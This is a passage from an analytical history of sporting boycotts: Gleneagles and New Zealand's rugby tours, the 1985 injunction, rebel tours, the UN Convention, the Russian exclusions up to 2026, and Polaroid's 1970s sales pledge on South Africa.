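The most visible penalty was the loss of the Commonwealth finance ministers' meeting, which was due to be held in Auckland shortly after the Springboks left. In June 1981 the Organisation of African Unity called on its members to seek a different venue and to demand New Zealand's exclusion from international sport (AfricanLII, *CM/Res.856 (XXXVII)*). Ramphal told Muldoon in London that month that he did not expect the meeting to take place in Auckland if the tour went ahead. The ministers met in the Bahamas instead. Ramphal said the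 governments had acted "in sadness, not retribution" and were protecting themselves from seeming to condone the tour.

Muldoon compared the decision to a boy tearing the wings off a butterfly and then crying because it could no longer fly (Papers Past, *'C'wealth wings torn'*). New Zealand's foreign minister reportedly refused to pay the $42,000 the country owed for preparing the Auckland meeting. The Secretariat's spokesman said it could do nothing to recover the money (Dekker, 1982, *Secretariat in dark over meeting costs*).

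Nigeria threatened mass boycotts of events that included New Zealand, and Muldoon threatened in turn to recommend leaving the Gleneagles Agreement. The tour also stopped bulk shipments of barracouta, a white fish, which New Zealand had sent to Nigeria in each of the previous two years. Officials reported that prices were falling and looked to Egypt for a new market, according to declassified papers in RNZ's *Documents reveal political cost for New Zealand of hosting 1981 Springboks Tour* (2021).

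When the Commonwealth leaders met in Melbourne later that year, Muldoon argued heatedly with Fraser, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. The final communiqué reaffirmed Gleneagles without defining it any more precisely, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs' *The Commonwealth Heads of Government Summit* (1981). Muldoon failed to get his defence of the tour into the official record, but the text that had let him act as he did stayed the same.

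Some African countries wanted New Zealand banned from the 1982 Commonwealth Games in Brisbane. Muldoon correctly predicted during the election campaign that there would be no boycott, and New Zealand competed. Papers Past's *Games rules change?* reported that by then he feared the Games federation might redraft its rules so that a majority could exclude New Zealand based on its own interpretation of Gleneagles. Unlike the agreement, such a rule would have been enforceable.

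Taxpayers and fish exporters lost far more than the rugby union, which escaped almost all of these costs. The union lost the coaching grant, and New Zealand's ambassador in Vienna wondered whether to offer the All Blacks the usual hospitality on their coming tour of Romania.

### How New Zealand differed from Britain

Muldoon had helped negotiate the Gleneagles Agreement, which Thatcher inherited. Thatcher could argue that she had no power to stop the Lions from touring South Africa. Muldoon could have stopped the Springboks' tour, and he defended his refusal to do so as a matter of principle. The South African Barbarians' visit to Britain is a closer parallel to the Springbok tour, although British ministers would probably have had to change immigration policy to keep that team out.

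Australia shows how effective the power was when a government used it. Gough Whitlam's Labor government, elected in 1972, banned tours involving South African teams, and Fraser's conservative government kept the ban, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Australia and the issue of apartheid in sport* (2020). The Springboks, who had toured Australia in 1971 amid violent protests, did not return while the ban lasted. The policy was politically easier for Fraser than it would have been for Muldoon because, as The Press' *Australia and the tour* (1981) noted, rugby mattered less to the Australian public than to many New Zealanders.

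## Tours that were stopped, and what stopped them

Norman Kirk kept the Springboks out with a letter eight years before Muldoon let them in. In April 1972, as leader of the opposition, Kirk had promised that a Labour government "would not stop the tour" and would leave the decision to the rugby union, according to The Press' *Mr Kirk adds name to tour petition* (1972). He won the election that November.

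### Kirk's letter, 1973

Kirk tried persuasion first. On 23 January 1973 he sent the union a report on what the tour would do to the country. The police expected "the greatest eruption of violence this country has ever known", and according to the report it was virtually certain that the 1974 Commonwealth Games in Christchurch would fail or have to be called off. The Games organisers had warned Kirk that the 1978 Commonwealth Games in Edmonton might not take place either, because a boycott would put Canada, which was also hosting the 1976 Olympics, in an awkward position, as McMenamin reported in *Springbok tour may mean no Games*.

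The union announced in early February that arrangements were proceeding, and repeated this after meeting Kirk in the middle of the month. Trevor Richards, who led the protest group Halt All Racist Tours, describes the next weeks in *The cancelled Springbok tour of 1973* (2023). Richards had just declared that all of New Zealand would need guarding day and night if the Springboks came. Kirk asked the group, through an Anglican minister, Bob Scott, to keep quiet. Richards understood that Kirk could not be seen to give in to protesters. The group had misgivings but agreed to wait.

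Two months of reasoned argument had failed to change the union's position when Kirk told a press conference on 10 April that he had written to it. The government saw "no alternative, pending selection on a genuine merit basis", to postponing the tour. The wording was polite but left the union no choice, since a foreign team could hardly come against the wishes of the government that controlled the border.

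Kirk broke his own public promise to stay out of the 1973 tour when he stopped it. NZHistory's *Stopping the 1973 tour* judges that the decision hurt Labour in the 1975 election and that the broken promise did the most harm. Muldoon called the cancellation "one issue on which people will change their vote".

Kirk had no power to stop tours abroad. In November 1973 the Petone rugby club was planning its own tour of South Africa, and he could only express disappointment, as The Press' *P.M. “Disappointed”* (1973) reported.

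### The 1985 injunction

New Zealand's Labour Party returned to office in 1984 under David Lange and refused to admit South African teams. Stopping an All Blacks tour of South Africa was harder. In a letter to the rugby union's chairman, Ces Blazey, printed in Papers Past, Lange wrote that the tour "must not proceed". He also wrote that New Zealanders were free to leave and return, and that no government "could or would interfere with that right".

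Blazey had suggested in 1981 that the union would obey a plain instruction. Now he indicated that he would accept a decision if Lange used the words "require" and "direct". Geoffrey Palmer, the deputy prime minister, used both words in his reply of 4 April 1985 and enclosed a unanimous resolution of Parliament urging the union to decline. Five days later Blazey reminded his council that the direction had no legal backing, and that nothing he had said in 1981 had to be treated as a commitment. On 17 April the council accepted the South African invitation. This makes it hard to believe that a direct request from Muldoon would have stopped the 1981 tour.

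*Busybodies, Cranks and Mischief-Makers* (Alexander, 2017) describes several legal arguments that opponents had already tried. In 1970 a Wellington bookseller, Roy Parsons, invoked an ancient writ that let the monarch forbid a subject to leave the realm. The judge held that only the Crown could use it for political purposes. In 1981 the courts refused to overturn the Springboks' visas. The same year a law lecturer, Jerome Elkind, asked the Human Rights Commission whether the Gleneagles Agreement created legal obligations. The Commission found the text "clearly a political and not a legal statement".

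The lawyers who succeeded in 1985 relied on the union's own constitution rather than on Gleneagles. As an incorporated society, the union had to act within its stated objects, and its rules gave it the job "to control, promote, foster and develop" amateur rugby throughout New Zealand. The lawyers argued that a tour which split the country, drove away schoolboy players and frightened sponsors would do the opposite. They worked without pay and drafted the claim before they had a client. The Auckland and North Harbour unions sympathised but would not be plaintiffs, so the lawyers approached Patrick Finnigan and Philip Recordon, members of two Auckland clubs.

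The union replied that two club members had no right to sue. It won that point in the High Court but lost it in the Court of Appeal on 21 June. The appeal judges agreed that the men had no contract with the union, but held that the special circumstances gave them enough interest in the decision to sue. Justice Cooke distinguished them from "busybodies, cranks and mischief-makers".

The team was due to leave before a trial could finish, so the plaintiffs asked for an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds things as they are until the court decides. Justice Maurice Casey granted it on Saturday 13 July. Papers Past's *Judge's injunction decision* reports that he found a strong prima facie case that the tour would not promote or develop the game, meaning the claim would succeed if the union had no answer to it. He also found it arguable that a majority of the council had shut their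 eyes to responsible public concern and become side-tracked into defending their right to choose opponents.

Casey then went beyond the ordinary rule that a society's officers must act in good faith. He said that because this decision mattered so much to the public, the council also had to act reasonably, much as a body with statutory powers must.

The plaintiffs' case was weaker on harm, because they could show no tangible loss of their own, so Casey relied on the public interest instead. He cited the government's direction, Parliament's resolution, the risk of bloodshed in South Africa and the "spirit of the Gleneagles agreement". The agreement had no legal force, and he used it only as evidence of the national interest.

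Gerald Orchard, a law professor, thought Casey had stretched the court's role. He said in Papers Past's *Court's role 'extended'* that the proper issue was whether the council believed the tour was in rugby's interests, but the judge seemed to be asking whether the court believed it. That is a serious objection, and a trial might have upheld it, but there was no trial. The union's lawyer had told the court that an injunction would in itself end the tour because new arrangements were impossible before 2 August, according to Lowe in *Injunction would stop tour*. The union cancelled the tour and the parties abandoned the case by agreement, as the headnote to lawreports.nz's *Finnigan v New Zealand Rugby Football Union Inc (No 3)* (1985) records, so no court decided whether the tour would have broken the rules.

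The result also depended on some luck and on the nerve of Finnigan and Recordon, who had to promise to cover the losses of the union, the players and the team doctor if the injunction proved unjustified.

### The Cavaliers

Casey's order restrained the union, its council and their agents, but not players acting for themselves. In 1986 nearly all the men chosen for the cancelled tour went to South Africa as the New Zealand Cavaliers, without the union's approval and amid rumours of large payments, although rugby was still an amateur game. They played four matches that the South Africans counted as full Tests, and lost three.

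This was a rebel tour, meaning the players went without their governing body's approval. The union banned the Cavaliers for two international matches. Younger players took their places, and several helped New Zealand win the first Rugby World Cup the next year. Stephen, in *How an All Blacks tour was blocked*, credits the injunction with ending New Zealand rugby's contacts with South Africa until apartheid was dismantled. That is true only of the union's contacts, since the Cavaliers toured despite the injunction.

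### Penalties on players

South Africa had played no official Test cricket since 1970, so South African promoters hired foreign players directly. In March 1982 a team of English professionals led by the batsman Graham Gooch toured the country, keeping the trip secret until they landed. The English board banned them from the national side for three years. India and Pakistan were due in England that summer, and the board could not risk either withdrawing.

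Other boards were harsher. Sri Lanka banned its rebels for 25 years and the West Indies banned theirs for life, but West Indian teams still toured in 1983 and 1984, reportedly for around $100,000 a player. Many of these players had little prospect of a regular international place, so they lost less from a ban than it seemed. Dozens of English professionals spent their winters playing in South African domestic cricket without penalty from their board.

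The United Nations tried publicity. From 1980 its Centre against Apartheid published a register of people who had competed in South Africa, compiled mainly from South African newspapers. An entry carried no penalty, but some sports bodies and governments acted on it. Athletes could have their names removed by promising in writing not to go back. By 1991 the consolidated list ran to 56 pages. Historians generally rate the register as effective. Its design was clever because the UN needed no power over the people it listed, though it depended entirely on others being willing to refuse them.

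In 1988 India refused visas to Gooch, by then England's captain, and several team-mates because of their South African links, and England's tour collapsed. Within months the International Cricket Conference, the game's world body, agreed that from 1989 anyone who played in South Africa would be banned from international cricket for at least four years. Players who had gone before then received an amnesty. Mike Gatting, a former England captain, still took a rebel team to South Africa in January 1990. Protests by black South Africans cut that tour short, and the organisers dropped a second one planned for the following season.

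The Commonwealth Games Federation adopted a code of conduct at Brisbane in 1982 that made observance of Gleneagles a condition of membership, roughly as Muldoon had feared. The federation could suspend the association of a country that seriously failed to honour the agreement, but it never used the code to exclude England or New Zealand.

In England, Leicester City Council banned the Leicester rugby club from a council ground for a year because the club had not condemned England's 1984 tour of South Africa, which three of its members had joined. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned the ban in 1985. Neither the club nor the players had broken any rule, and the council could not punish a private body for declining to endorse its views. The judge in New Zealand that year had enforced the union's own rules, but the Leicester club had no comparable rule.

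### The 1985 Convention

A treaty could have supplied such a rule by requiring governments to make one. Governments overwhelmingly supported the principle in a non-binding resolution, but more of them abstained on a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution, *Apartheid in sports* (1982), by 138 votes to one with seven abstentions, and Australia, Austria and Belgium voted for it. Three years later the Assembly adopted the International Convention against Apartheid in Sports by 125 votes to none, but with 24 abstentions, according to its *Policies of apartheid of the Government of South Africa* (1986).

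Besides not permitting sporting contact with South Africa, governments that joined the Convention had to treat contracts for matches there as unenforceable and press for the country's expulsion from every sports federation, according to the text published by the United Nations. Article 10 also required them to refuse entry to athletes of any nationality who had competed in South Africa and were coming to play sport. A British cricketer who had played in South Africa could therefore be barred from playing in a member country, even though Britain had not joined.

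Every government whose national rugby union had sent or received a touring side stayed out of the Convention. The United Nations list of signatures and ratifications does not include Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Ireland, France or the United States. When the General Assembly voted in November 1989 on supporting the Convention's monitoring commission, the United States cast the only vote against and the other six abstained, according to the country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *Support for the work of the Commission against Apartheid in Sports* (1989).

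The obstacle was probably that the Convention obliged governments to ensure that individual athletes did not go to South Africa. Thatcher, Muldoon, Lange and the Irish foreign minister Brian Lenihan disagreed about much else, but each had said that a government should not stop its citizens travelling. Dislike of the boycott cannot fully explain the resistance, because Australia had been refusing South African teams for years and Lange's government did the same.

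India's accession to the treaty in 1990 mattered to cricketers because they wanted to play there, while ratification by Mongolia and Bolivia probably made little difference to rugby players.

### Counting the tours

The table counts tours rather than matches to help gauge how much contact Gleneagles prevented. A rugby tour counts if South Africa played at least one full Test against the British Lions or the national side of England, Scotland, Wales, Ireland, France, Australia or New Zealand, and the other side's union had approved the tour. The Springboks' 1969–70 visit to Britain and Ireland counts as one tour. The periods run from mid-June to mid-June so that the agreement falls on the boundary between two of them.

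| Period | Rugby: Commonwealth unions | Rugby: France and Ireland | Official cricket series | Rebel tours, both sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–72 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1972–77 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977–82 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1982–87 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Commonwealth column lists the Lions tours of 1968, 1974 and 1980; the All Blacks' tours of South Africa in 1970 and 1976; Australia's tour in 1969; England's in 1972 and 1984; and the Springboks' tours of Britain and Ireland (1969–70), Australia (1971) and New Zealand (1981). The Irish union was also involved in the Lions tours and the 1969–70 tour. The tours in the next column are all France's, except Ireland's in 1981. The rebel tours are six cricket tours and the Cavaliers' rugby tour.

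Rugby contact with South Africa had already fallen by more than half before the leaders met at Gleneagles, and it did not fall further in the next five years. France and Ireland, whose governments had promised nothing, make a rough control group, and they had the same number of tours as the Commonwealth unions in the five years on either side of the agreement. The agreement could not deter official Test cricket, which had stopped seven years earlier.

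The numbers are small and depend on which tours are counted. The South American Jaguars, a side made up almost entirely of Argentines, played four Test series against South Africa between 1980 and 1984, although Argentina's government had forbidden its teams to go. Including them would raise the total for the years after 1977. The total for the years before would also rise if it included the several private cricket sides that toured in the 1970s without penalty.

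The table also can't show tours that nobody arranged, and there might have been more tours without the agreement. New Zealand called off a Māori team's tour of South Africa in 1977, and the Springboks never made a visit to Britain planned for 1978. But the South African board's president, Danie Craven, had flown to London in February 1977 to save the British visit, so it was already in trouble four months before Gleneagles. By a generous estimate, the agreement prevented two major rugby tours in its first five years, but it may have prevented none.

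After England's tour of 1984, none of these unions sent an official team to South Africa or received one from there until the boycott ended. Although the text of Gleneagles had not changed, New Zealand had discovered in 1981 how much trouble a tour could cause, and conditions in South Africa had changed by 1985, when the government declared a state of emergency. That December the South African board announced that it would not invite the Lions for 1986. It made this decision because of the emergency and the threat of a boycott of the Commonwealth Games in Edinburgh.

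### An effective boycott, or nothing at all

The Commonwealth's archive page describes an "effective boycott". That is wrong for the first five years, and it fits the table only from about 1985, if the rebel tours are left out. The claim is better if it means that the agreement gave campaigners a standard to quote. African governments, protesters and eventually Casey all used the agreement to describe what New Zealand ought to be doing, and the Games Federation wrote it into an enforceable code.

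The Anti-Apartheid Movement, the main British campaign group, took the opposite view. According to its archive's catalogue note on the Commonwealth Secretariat's leaflet *The Gleneagles Agreement* (1977), Britain's Conservative government "did nothing to implement the Agreement" in the 1980s. Taken literally, this is unfair, because ministers wrote letters, refused paid leave and kept Sports Council money out of the 1980 tour. In June 1982 the sports minister, Neil Macfarlane, agreed that British players who planned to join a world team in Johannesburg would be breaching Gleneagles. He had written to the president of the Rugby Football Union and met him twice, and his colleagues had approached the Scottish and Welsh unions. "Regrettably, none of the home unions has been persuaded to withdraw its support," he told Parliament.

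Still, the charge is close to the truth as a description of results. Ministers' appeals stopped few, if any, major British tours, and England toured South Africa in 1984 after seven years of them. The government never cut the unions' ordinary grants, the one penalty it had readily available.

Nigeria led a boycott of the 1986 Commonwealth Games in Edinburgh to protest against Thatcher's policy on South Africa, and 32 of the 59 eligible teams stayed away.

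## What sporting isolation did to opinion in South Africa and Russia

The boycott of South Africa was incomplete, since some tours went ahead after 1977, but that does not show whether it changed the minds of white South Africans. Since 2022 many sports bodies have excluded Russian teams over the invasion of Ukraine, and some supporters of the exclusion hoped it would turn Russians against their government.

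### The theory of pressure and its rival

A pressure sanction in sport can change policy only through a chain of events. Foreign teams stop playing the country, and its people lose something they value. The loss makes them discontented, and they blame their own government rather than the foreigners who refuse to play. Their discontent then has to reach ministers through elections, the ruling party's members or people with influence. Ministers then have to decide that changing the policy would harm them less than the discontent does.

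Michael Payne, a former International Olympic Committee (IOC) executive, relied on this reasoning in February 2022. He said in Firstpost's *Sporting sanctions can land significant blow on Russian president Vladimir Putin* that Putin might not care about foreign opinion, but "he has to care what the Russian people think of him".

The rival prediction is that outside pressure can rally people behind their government, as the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung argued in 1967 about economic sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia. Leaders can present the sanction as an attack on the whole nation, which makes anyone who agrees with the foreigners look disloyal.

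Because both theories predict that fans will resent their exclusion, the useful evidence for choosing between them is about whom the fans blame, not whether they are upset.

### What white South Africans minded

Histories of the boycott often cite a 1977 survey in which white South Africans ranked the lack of international sport among the three most damaging consequences of apartheid. The survey is decent evidence that they minded the loss, but it doesn't show that they wanted apartheid to end. A voter could miss matches against the All Blacks and still think white rule was worth losing them.

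Some sportsmen did blame the government. In April 1971 leading white cricketers walked off the field at Newlands in Cape Town after ministers refused to let two players who were not white join a tour of Australia. The cricketers wanted players selected on merit, but said nothing about votes for black South Africans.

Election results were less encouraging. In November 1977, five months after Gleneagles and in the same month that the United Nations imposed a mandatory arms embargo, the ruling National Party won 134 of 165 seats, its largest majority. The prime minister, John Vorster, had campaigned against foreign interference. This looks like the rally that Galtung's argument predicts, although the main opposition party had also broken up that year. In 1987, when sanctions were much tighter, the official opposition became the Conservative Party, which thought the government was conceding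 too much.

White fans also had substitutes. South African golfers kept playing around the world, boxers could still fight abroad, and Formula One visited until 1985. Rebel tours offered some cricket and rugby.

### Pretoria's changes to sports policy

The government did change its policy on sport. In 1964 the interior minister, Jan de Klerk, insisted that the Olympic team would not be racially integrated, and South Africa lost its invitation. A year later the prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, made clear that Maori players were unwelcome, and New Zealand called off its 1967 rugby tour. Vorster, his successor, dropped the objection, which allowed the All Blacks to come in 1970. Some of his MPs broke away over this and other reforms, formed a new party and lost every seat at the 1970 election. White voters evidently would not punish the government for a concession that brought rugby back.

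Vorster made only limited concessions. In 1968 he refused to receive an England cricket team that included Basil D'Oliveira, a coloured player born in Cape Town, and South Africa's official Test cricket ended soon afterwards. In 1971 he announced a "multinational" policy, which treated the country's racial groups as separate nations that could compete against one another at events with foreign competitors. A change in 1976 allowed racial groups to compete against one another at lower levels too. In 1979 Loftus Versfeld, the rugby stadium in Pretoria, had its first desegregated crowd, for a boxing match between the American John Tate and the South African Gerrie Coetzee.

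Disabled sport is the clearest example of cause and effect. The organisers of the 1976 Paralympics in Toronto refused to accept an all-white team, and South Africa integrated its teams from 1975. The demand was specific, and South Africa could be certain of the reward for meeting it.

In other cases, the South African government tried to change foreign opinion instead. Snyders's *Regaining Lost Ground and Countering the Anti-Apartheid Sports Movement* examines how a lobby group, the Committee for Fairness in Sport, and the secret service, the Bureau of State Security, contributed to this effort between 1973 and 1978. The reforms were shallow, as a National Party politician admitted in 1979.

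The reforms earned little relief because the campaign's aim had widened. MacLean (2014), in *Revisiting (and revising?) sports boycotts*, dates the call for a boycott to the 1950s, and at first many supporters objected to segregated teams. By the late 1970s the non-racial sports movement inside South Africa had adopted the slogan "no normal sport in an abnormal society". Campaigners had good reason for this, since a black player who could join a white club still could not vote or live nearby. But the wider aim also meant that Pretoria could no longer regain its fixtures by reforming sport, which weakened its incentive to do so.

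The best evidence that discontent turned into political pressure comes from late in the boycott. In October 1988 Danie Craven and Louis Luyt, two of the most powerful men in white rugby, went to Harare to meet the African National Congress (ANC), then illegal in South Africa, and discuss uniting the sport. The government was furious. Craven had spent years defending tours, but he wanted Test matches and had concluded that the ANC could deliver them when his own government could not.

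### The 1992 referendum

President F. W. de Klerk, Jan's son, legalised the ANC in February 1990 and began negotiations. Cricket's world body readmitted South Africa in 1991. In February 1992, after the Conservatives won a by-election in a safe National Party seat, de Klerk called a referendum asking white voters whether to continue the negotiations.

South Africa's cricketers were meanwhile playing in their first World Cup, in Australia and New Zealand. Supporters of a yes vote warned that a no vote would bring back isolation, in sport as well as trade. On 17 March, 68.7 per cent voted yes, and five days later the team played its semi-final.

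The timing was lucky for de Klerk, since voters could watch on television what they stood to lose. How many votes this changed is unknown, and voters were also weighing renewed economic sanctions and the danger of civil war. The referendum came two years after the government had changed course, so the result could be evidence that sport helped to protect the new policy, but not that sport produced it.

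The rugby crowd at Ellis Park in Johannesburg that August is a reason for caution. The ANC had agreed to the return of Test rugby on condition that nobody played the old anthem, *Die Stem*. The crowd sang it during a planned minute's silence, and the stadium also played it. Many of the spectators had probably voted yes, but they did not seem to think they had given anything up to get rugby back.

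### What historians credit the boycott with

Douglas Booth, a historian of South African sport, distinguishes the early campaign against segregation in sport from the later one against apartheid as a whole, and he is wary of treating the boycott as a direct cause of the political settlement. The evidence that the boycott changed sport is much stronger than the evidence that it changed the political system.

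The political scientist David Black attributes sport's leverage to its power to stir national feeling, which made it a natural focus for opponents of apartheid. He regards the effect of sporting isolation on white South Africans as largely psychological and hard to separate from that of other sanctions. Bruce Kidd, a Canadian Olympic runner who became an academic and campaigned for the boycott, was more confident. In the early 1990s he wrote that isolation had worked as a quarantine, but that a "cure" was still needed in the form of help for non-racial sport.

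Kidd had joined the campaign he was judging, but even he saw it as support for the resistance inside South Africa. There are strong competing explanations for the government's decision to negotiate. The townships were in revolt from 1984. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans and the currency collapsed, and by 1990 the Soviet threat that Pretoria had long invoked was disappearing. Each of these would have given the government a reason to negotiate even if no white South African had cared about rugby. At most, the boycott made whites readier to accept a change that other pressures had forced on their leaders.

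### The recommendation of February 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the IOC recommended that international federations and event organisers not invite or admit athletes from Russia or from Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. Organisers who could not do this at short notice were to accept them only as neutrals, without flags or anthems. In "very extreme circumstances" an organisation could decide for itself what to do. The IOC also withdrew the Olympic Order, its highest award, from Putin.

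Like the Gleneagles text, the IOC's call was advice to bodies that would make their own decisions. The International Paralympic Committee had to decide at once because its Winter Games in Beijing opened that Friday (DW, *IOC calls on federations to exclude Russia and Belarus*, 2022). It chose to let Russian and Belarusian athletes compete as neutrals, then reversed its decision within a day when other teams threatened not to compete.

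The IOC cited the integrity of competitions and the safety of participants as its reasons, and said that sport should not punish athletes for their governments' decisions. It did not claim to be putting pressure on the Russian public, though others wanted to do so. *My Country, Right or Wrong* (Volkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) quotes Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, arguing for closing borders on the grounds that Russians should "live in their own world until they change their philosophy".

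In a comment, Play the Game (2026), an organisation that promotes ethics in sport, defends the ban on different grounds. It argues that exclusion "was not designed to stop tanks" but to make it harder to turn sport into propaganda, and that state television had to fall back on archive footage. On that reasoning, the ban is partly a denial sanction, which could succeed without changing any Russian's mind but would stop working as soon as the teams returned.

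In March 2023 the IOC advised federations to readmit individuals as neutrals, and that October it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, which had taken in sports bodies from occupied parts of Ukraine. The IOC later said that federations' policies ranged from full admission with flag and anthem to no return at all. The restrictions were severe at the Olympics. Russia sent 335 athletes to Tokyo in 2021 and 209 to Beijing in 2022, while 20 neutrals competed at the 2026 Winter Games, according to WTOP's *IOC urges sports to let Belarus athletes compete again* (2026). Fifteen Russians competed in Paris in 2024.

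### The price of Wimbledon's ban

In 2022 the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, and the Lawn Tennis Association, the British governing body, barred Russian and Belarusian players from their tournaments. The club had considered guidance from the British government. The men's and women's professional tours, the ATP and the WTA, penalised the club by awarding no ranking points at Wimbledon. The ATP called the ban inconsistent with its rankings agreement, and the WTA's chief executive, Steve Simon, said that players should not suffer for their nationality, as RNZ (2022) reported. The ITF, the sport's world governing body, withdrew points from the junior and wheelchair events too.

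The WTA then fined the LTA and the club a total of $1 million, according to The Tribune. Tennis Majors' *ATP Tour fines UK’s LTA $1 million* puts the LTA's share at $750,000. The ATP fined the LTA a further $1 million in December and reportedly threatened to expel it if it repeated the ban, according to Sport Resolutions (2022). The LTA complained of a lack of empathy for Ukraine. In March 2023 Wimbledon let the Russians back, and the ATP (2023) and the WTA thanked the organisers for "a workable solution".

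The IOC had advised exclusion, but its advice did not protect the British organisers from penalties under the tours' contracts. In the week of the ATP's fine, IOC president Thomas Bach criticised the British government for interfering. The organisers had their government's support, but the tours' binding rule ended their voluntary ban in less than a year.

### The return, and the position in late 2026

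The Paralympic movement was among the first to loosen its rules. In September 2025 its members voted not to maintain the ban, and Russians won eight gold medals at the 2026 Winter Paralympics (Garvey, *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC's Provisional Ban Lift?*, 2026). Judo was the first sport to restore full participation. In December 2025 the IOC asked federations to readmit young athletes, and in April 2026 World Aquatics, the swimming federation, admitted senior Russians on the same terms as other athletes. On 7 May the IOC lifted its restrictions on Belarusians (Reuters, *International Olympic Committee lifts restrictions on Belarusian athletes*, 2026).

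On 7 July the IOC (2026) provisionally lifted the Russian committee's suspension and ended its recommendations against Russian athletes, subject to extra drug testing. It said it still condemned the invasion. It let each federation decide on flags and anthems and put off its own decision about the 2028 Olympics. Football's ban was still in place after qualifying for that summer's World Cup, although FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, had said it was time to revisit it, according to Great Game Lab's *Are Russians Watching?*.

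The International Ice Hockey Federation resisted longer, but on 30 October the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) ordered it to admit Russian teams to five tournaments, starting with the world junior championship in Canada on 26 December. The federation had cited safety, but CAS (2026) announced that the panel found too little evidence of a risk. The federation told the Associated Press that it would comply with the ruling (*Russia must be allowed to return to international hockey, court rules*, 2026), but it later decided to appeal to Switzerland's highest court. The sports lawyer Antoine Duval gives the appeal very little chance of success, according to The Insider (2026).

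*Moscow gets benched* (Pyatnitskaya, 2026) reports that Canada and Finland then held out against the hockey team, and that other host governments threatened to refuse visas even to Russians who already competed as neutrals. Visa refusals could affect many events, since all the World Cup ski races are in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of shared visa rules, and the figure skating world championships are in Finland in March 2027.

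On 23 November the European Commission proposed a new sanctions package. AFP's *EU proposes banning Russian athletes from sports events* (2026) describes a ban on Russian athletes and teams competing in the European Union, while The Insider's *EU unveils new sanctions package against Russia* (2026) describes a narrower ban on competing under the Russian flag. The EU had not adopted the proposal by early December and was also considering a visa ban for all Russian athletes. Sports bodies were easing restrictions while governments moved to impose binding ones, as Australia had done with the Springboks.

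### What Russians told pollsters

The exclusion followed an earlier dispute over doping, in which the Russian public had already taken sides. In July 2016 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 14 per cent believed Russian athletes had doped at the Sochi Winter Olympics, while 71 per cent thought the evidence unconvincing (The Moscow Times, *Russians do not believe results of WADA's investigation on doping*, 2016). Russia had not competed under its own flag at an Olympics since 2016.

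That history probably shaped the response in 2022. A poll published that March by the state news agency TASS found that 62 per cent thought Russian athletes would have been suspended in any case, while 32 per cent thought the military operation was the only reason. According to Penland (2022), in *24% of Russians Want to Host their Own International Sports Events*, 91 per cent knew of the suspensions. If the poll is even roughly right, most people knew of the suspensions but did not blame them on the war.

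A later survey by the state pollster VCIOM, apparently from July 2025, found that 87 per cent called the restrictions unfair and 95 per cent wanted them lifted, according to TASS. Payne's and Galtung's theories would both predict such resentment.

Support for the Russian government rose at the start of the war. Putin's approval went from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent at the end of March, and 81 per cent supported the troops, a Levada pollster wrote in Prospect's *Putin is genuinely popular here—for now* (2022). Little of this rise can be attributed to sporting isolation, because the invasion and the economic sanctions came in the same weeks. Three-quarters of respondents told the Levada Center that year that Russia should continue its policy despite sanctions, and they named rising prices as the main consequence.

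In a May 2024 Levada Center survey, 40 per cent of respondents who disapproved of Putin favoured concessions to escape sanctions, compared with 21 per cent of those who could barely afford food. Opposition to Putin was a better predictor of support for concessions than hardship, though a single survey cannot separate cause from effect.

Sport may also have mattered less to Russians than Payne supposed, and sporting isolation puts little pressure on people who have stopped watching. The share who followed the Olympics fell from 85 per cent in 2016 to 52 per cent in 2021, before the invasion, according to the Levada Center's *Tokyo 2020 Olympics*. In August 2024, The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians used to love the Olympics. This year, not so much* described a public turning away from the Games.

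All these figures should be treated with caution. Chapkovski and Zakharov (2022), in *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war*, point out that the true number of opponents is hard to establish when the state threatens them with up to 15 years in prison. Russia Matters' *Latest Russian Polls* (2022) also cites the influence of state propaganda. Fear presumably inflates reported support for the war, and may also discourage people from telling pollsters that the war cost Russia its place in sport. Even if everyone answered frankly, none of these surveys would separate the effect of losing sport from that of everything else that happened after February 2022.

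### Blame, and the means to act on it

White South Africans minded their sporting isolation, and a few influential ones eventually put pressure on their government because of it. There is only thin evidence that it changed how whites in general thought about apartheid. For Russia, there is good evidence that people resented their exclusion, some evidence that they blamed foreigners, and none that it turned them against the war.

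The boycott of South Africa was less complete than that of Russia but had the clearer effect on its target population. South Africa still hosted the Lions and England, while Russia's Olympic teams shrank by more than nine-tenths. But South Africans had far longer to feel the loss, white South Africans could vote, and the country's rugby officials could fly to Harare and return home. Russians who blame Putin for the lost fixtures have no comparable way to hold him accountable.

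## Polaroid, computers and arms: withholding technology from South Africa

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras and film, promised in January 1971 to stop selling to the South African government. The promise is the closest historical parallel to an AI company's pledge because it was voluntary and concerned Polaroid's own customers. It was also partly a denial sanction, because campaigners wanted to keep the film out of the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry. In September 1975 the office that administered the passbooks was still ordering Polaroid film.

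### The card on the notice board

Black South Africans had to carry a pass book, an identity document with a photograph, which the police used to control where they lived and worked. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a research scientist at Polaroid's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and her colleague Ken Williams noticed an identity card on a company bulletin board. Hunter recalled, in an account that Jones relates in the *Boston Art Review*, that the card had the face of one of Williams's workmates and an African name, with "Department of South Africa" underneath.

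The two founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. Unger (1970), in *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy*, reported that more than 200 people, most of them workers, attended its rally near the company's offices that October. The movement wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa altogether and to give the profits it had earned there to African liberation movements.

Polaroid first said in a memorandum that it had found "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government was using the company's ID-2 identification system to enforce apartheid, according to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*. Two weeks after the rally, the company said it would halt sales of anything that might serve the apartheid programme, directly or indirectly (The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970)). The workers still wanted a complete withdrawal, and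 on 27 October they called for a boycott.

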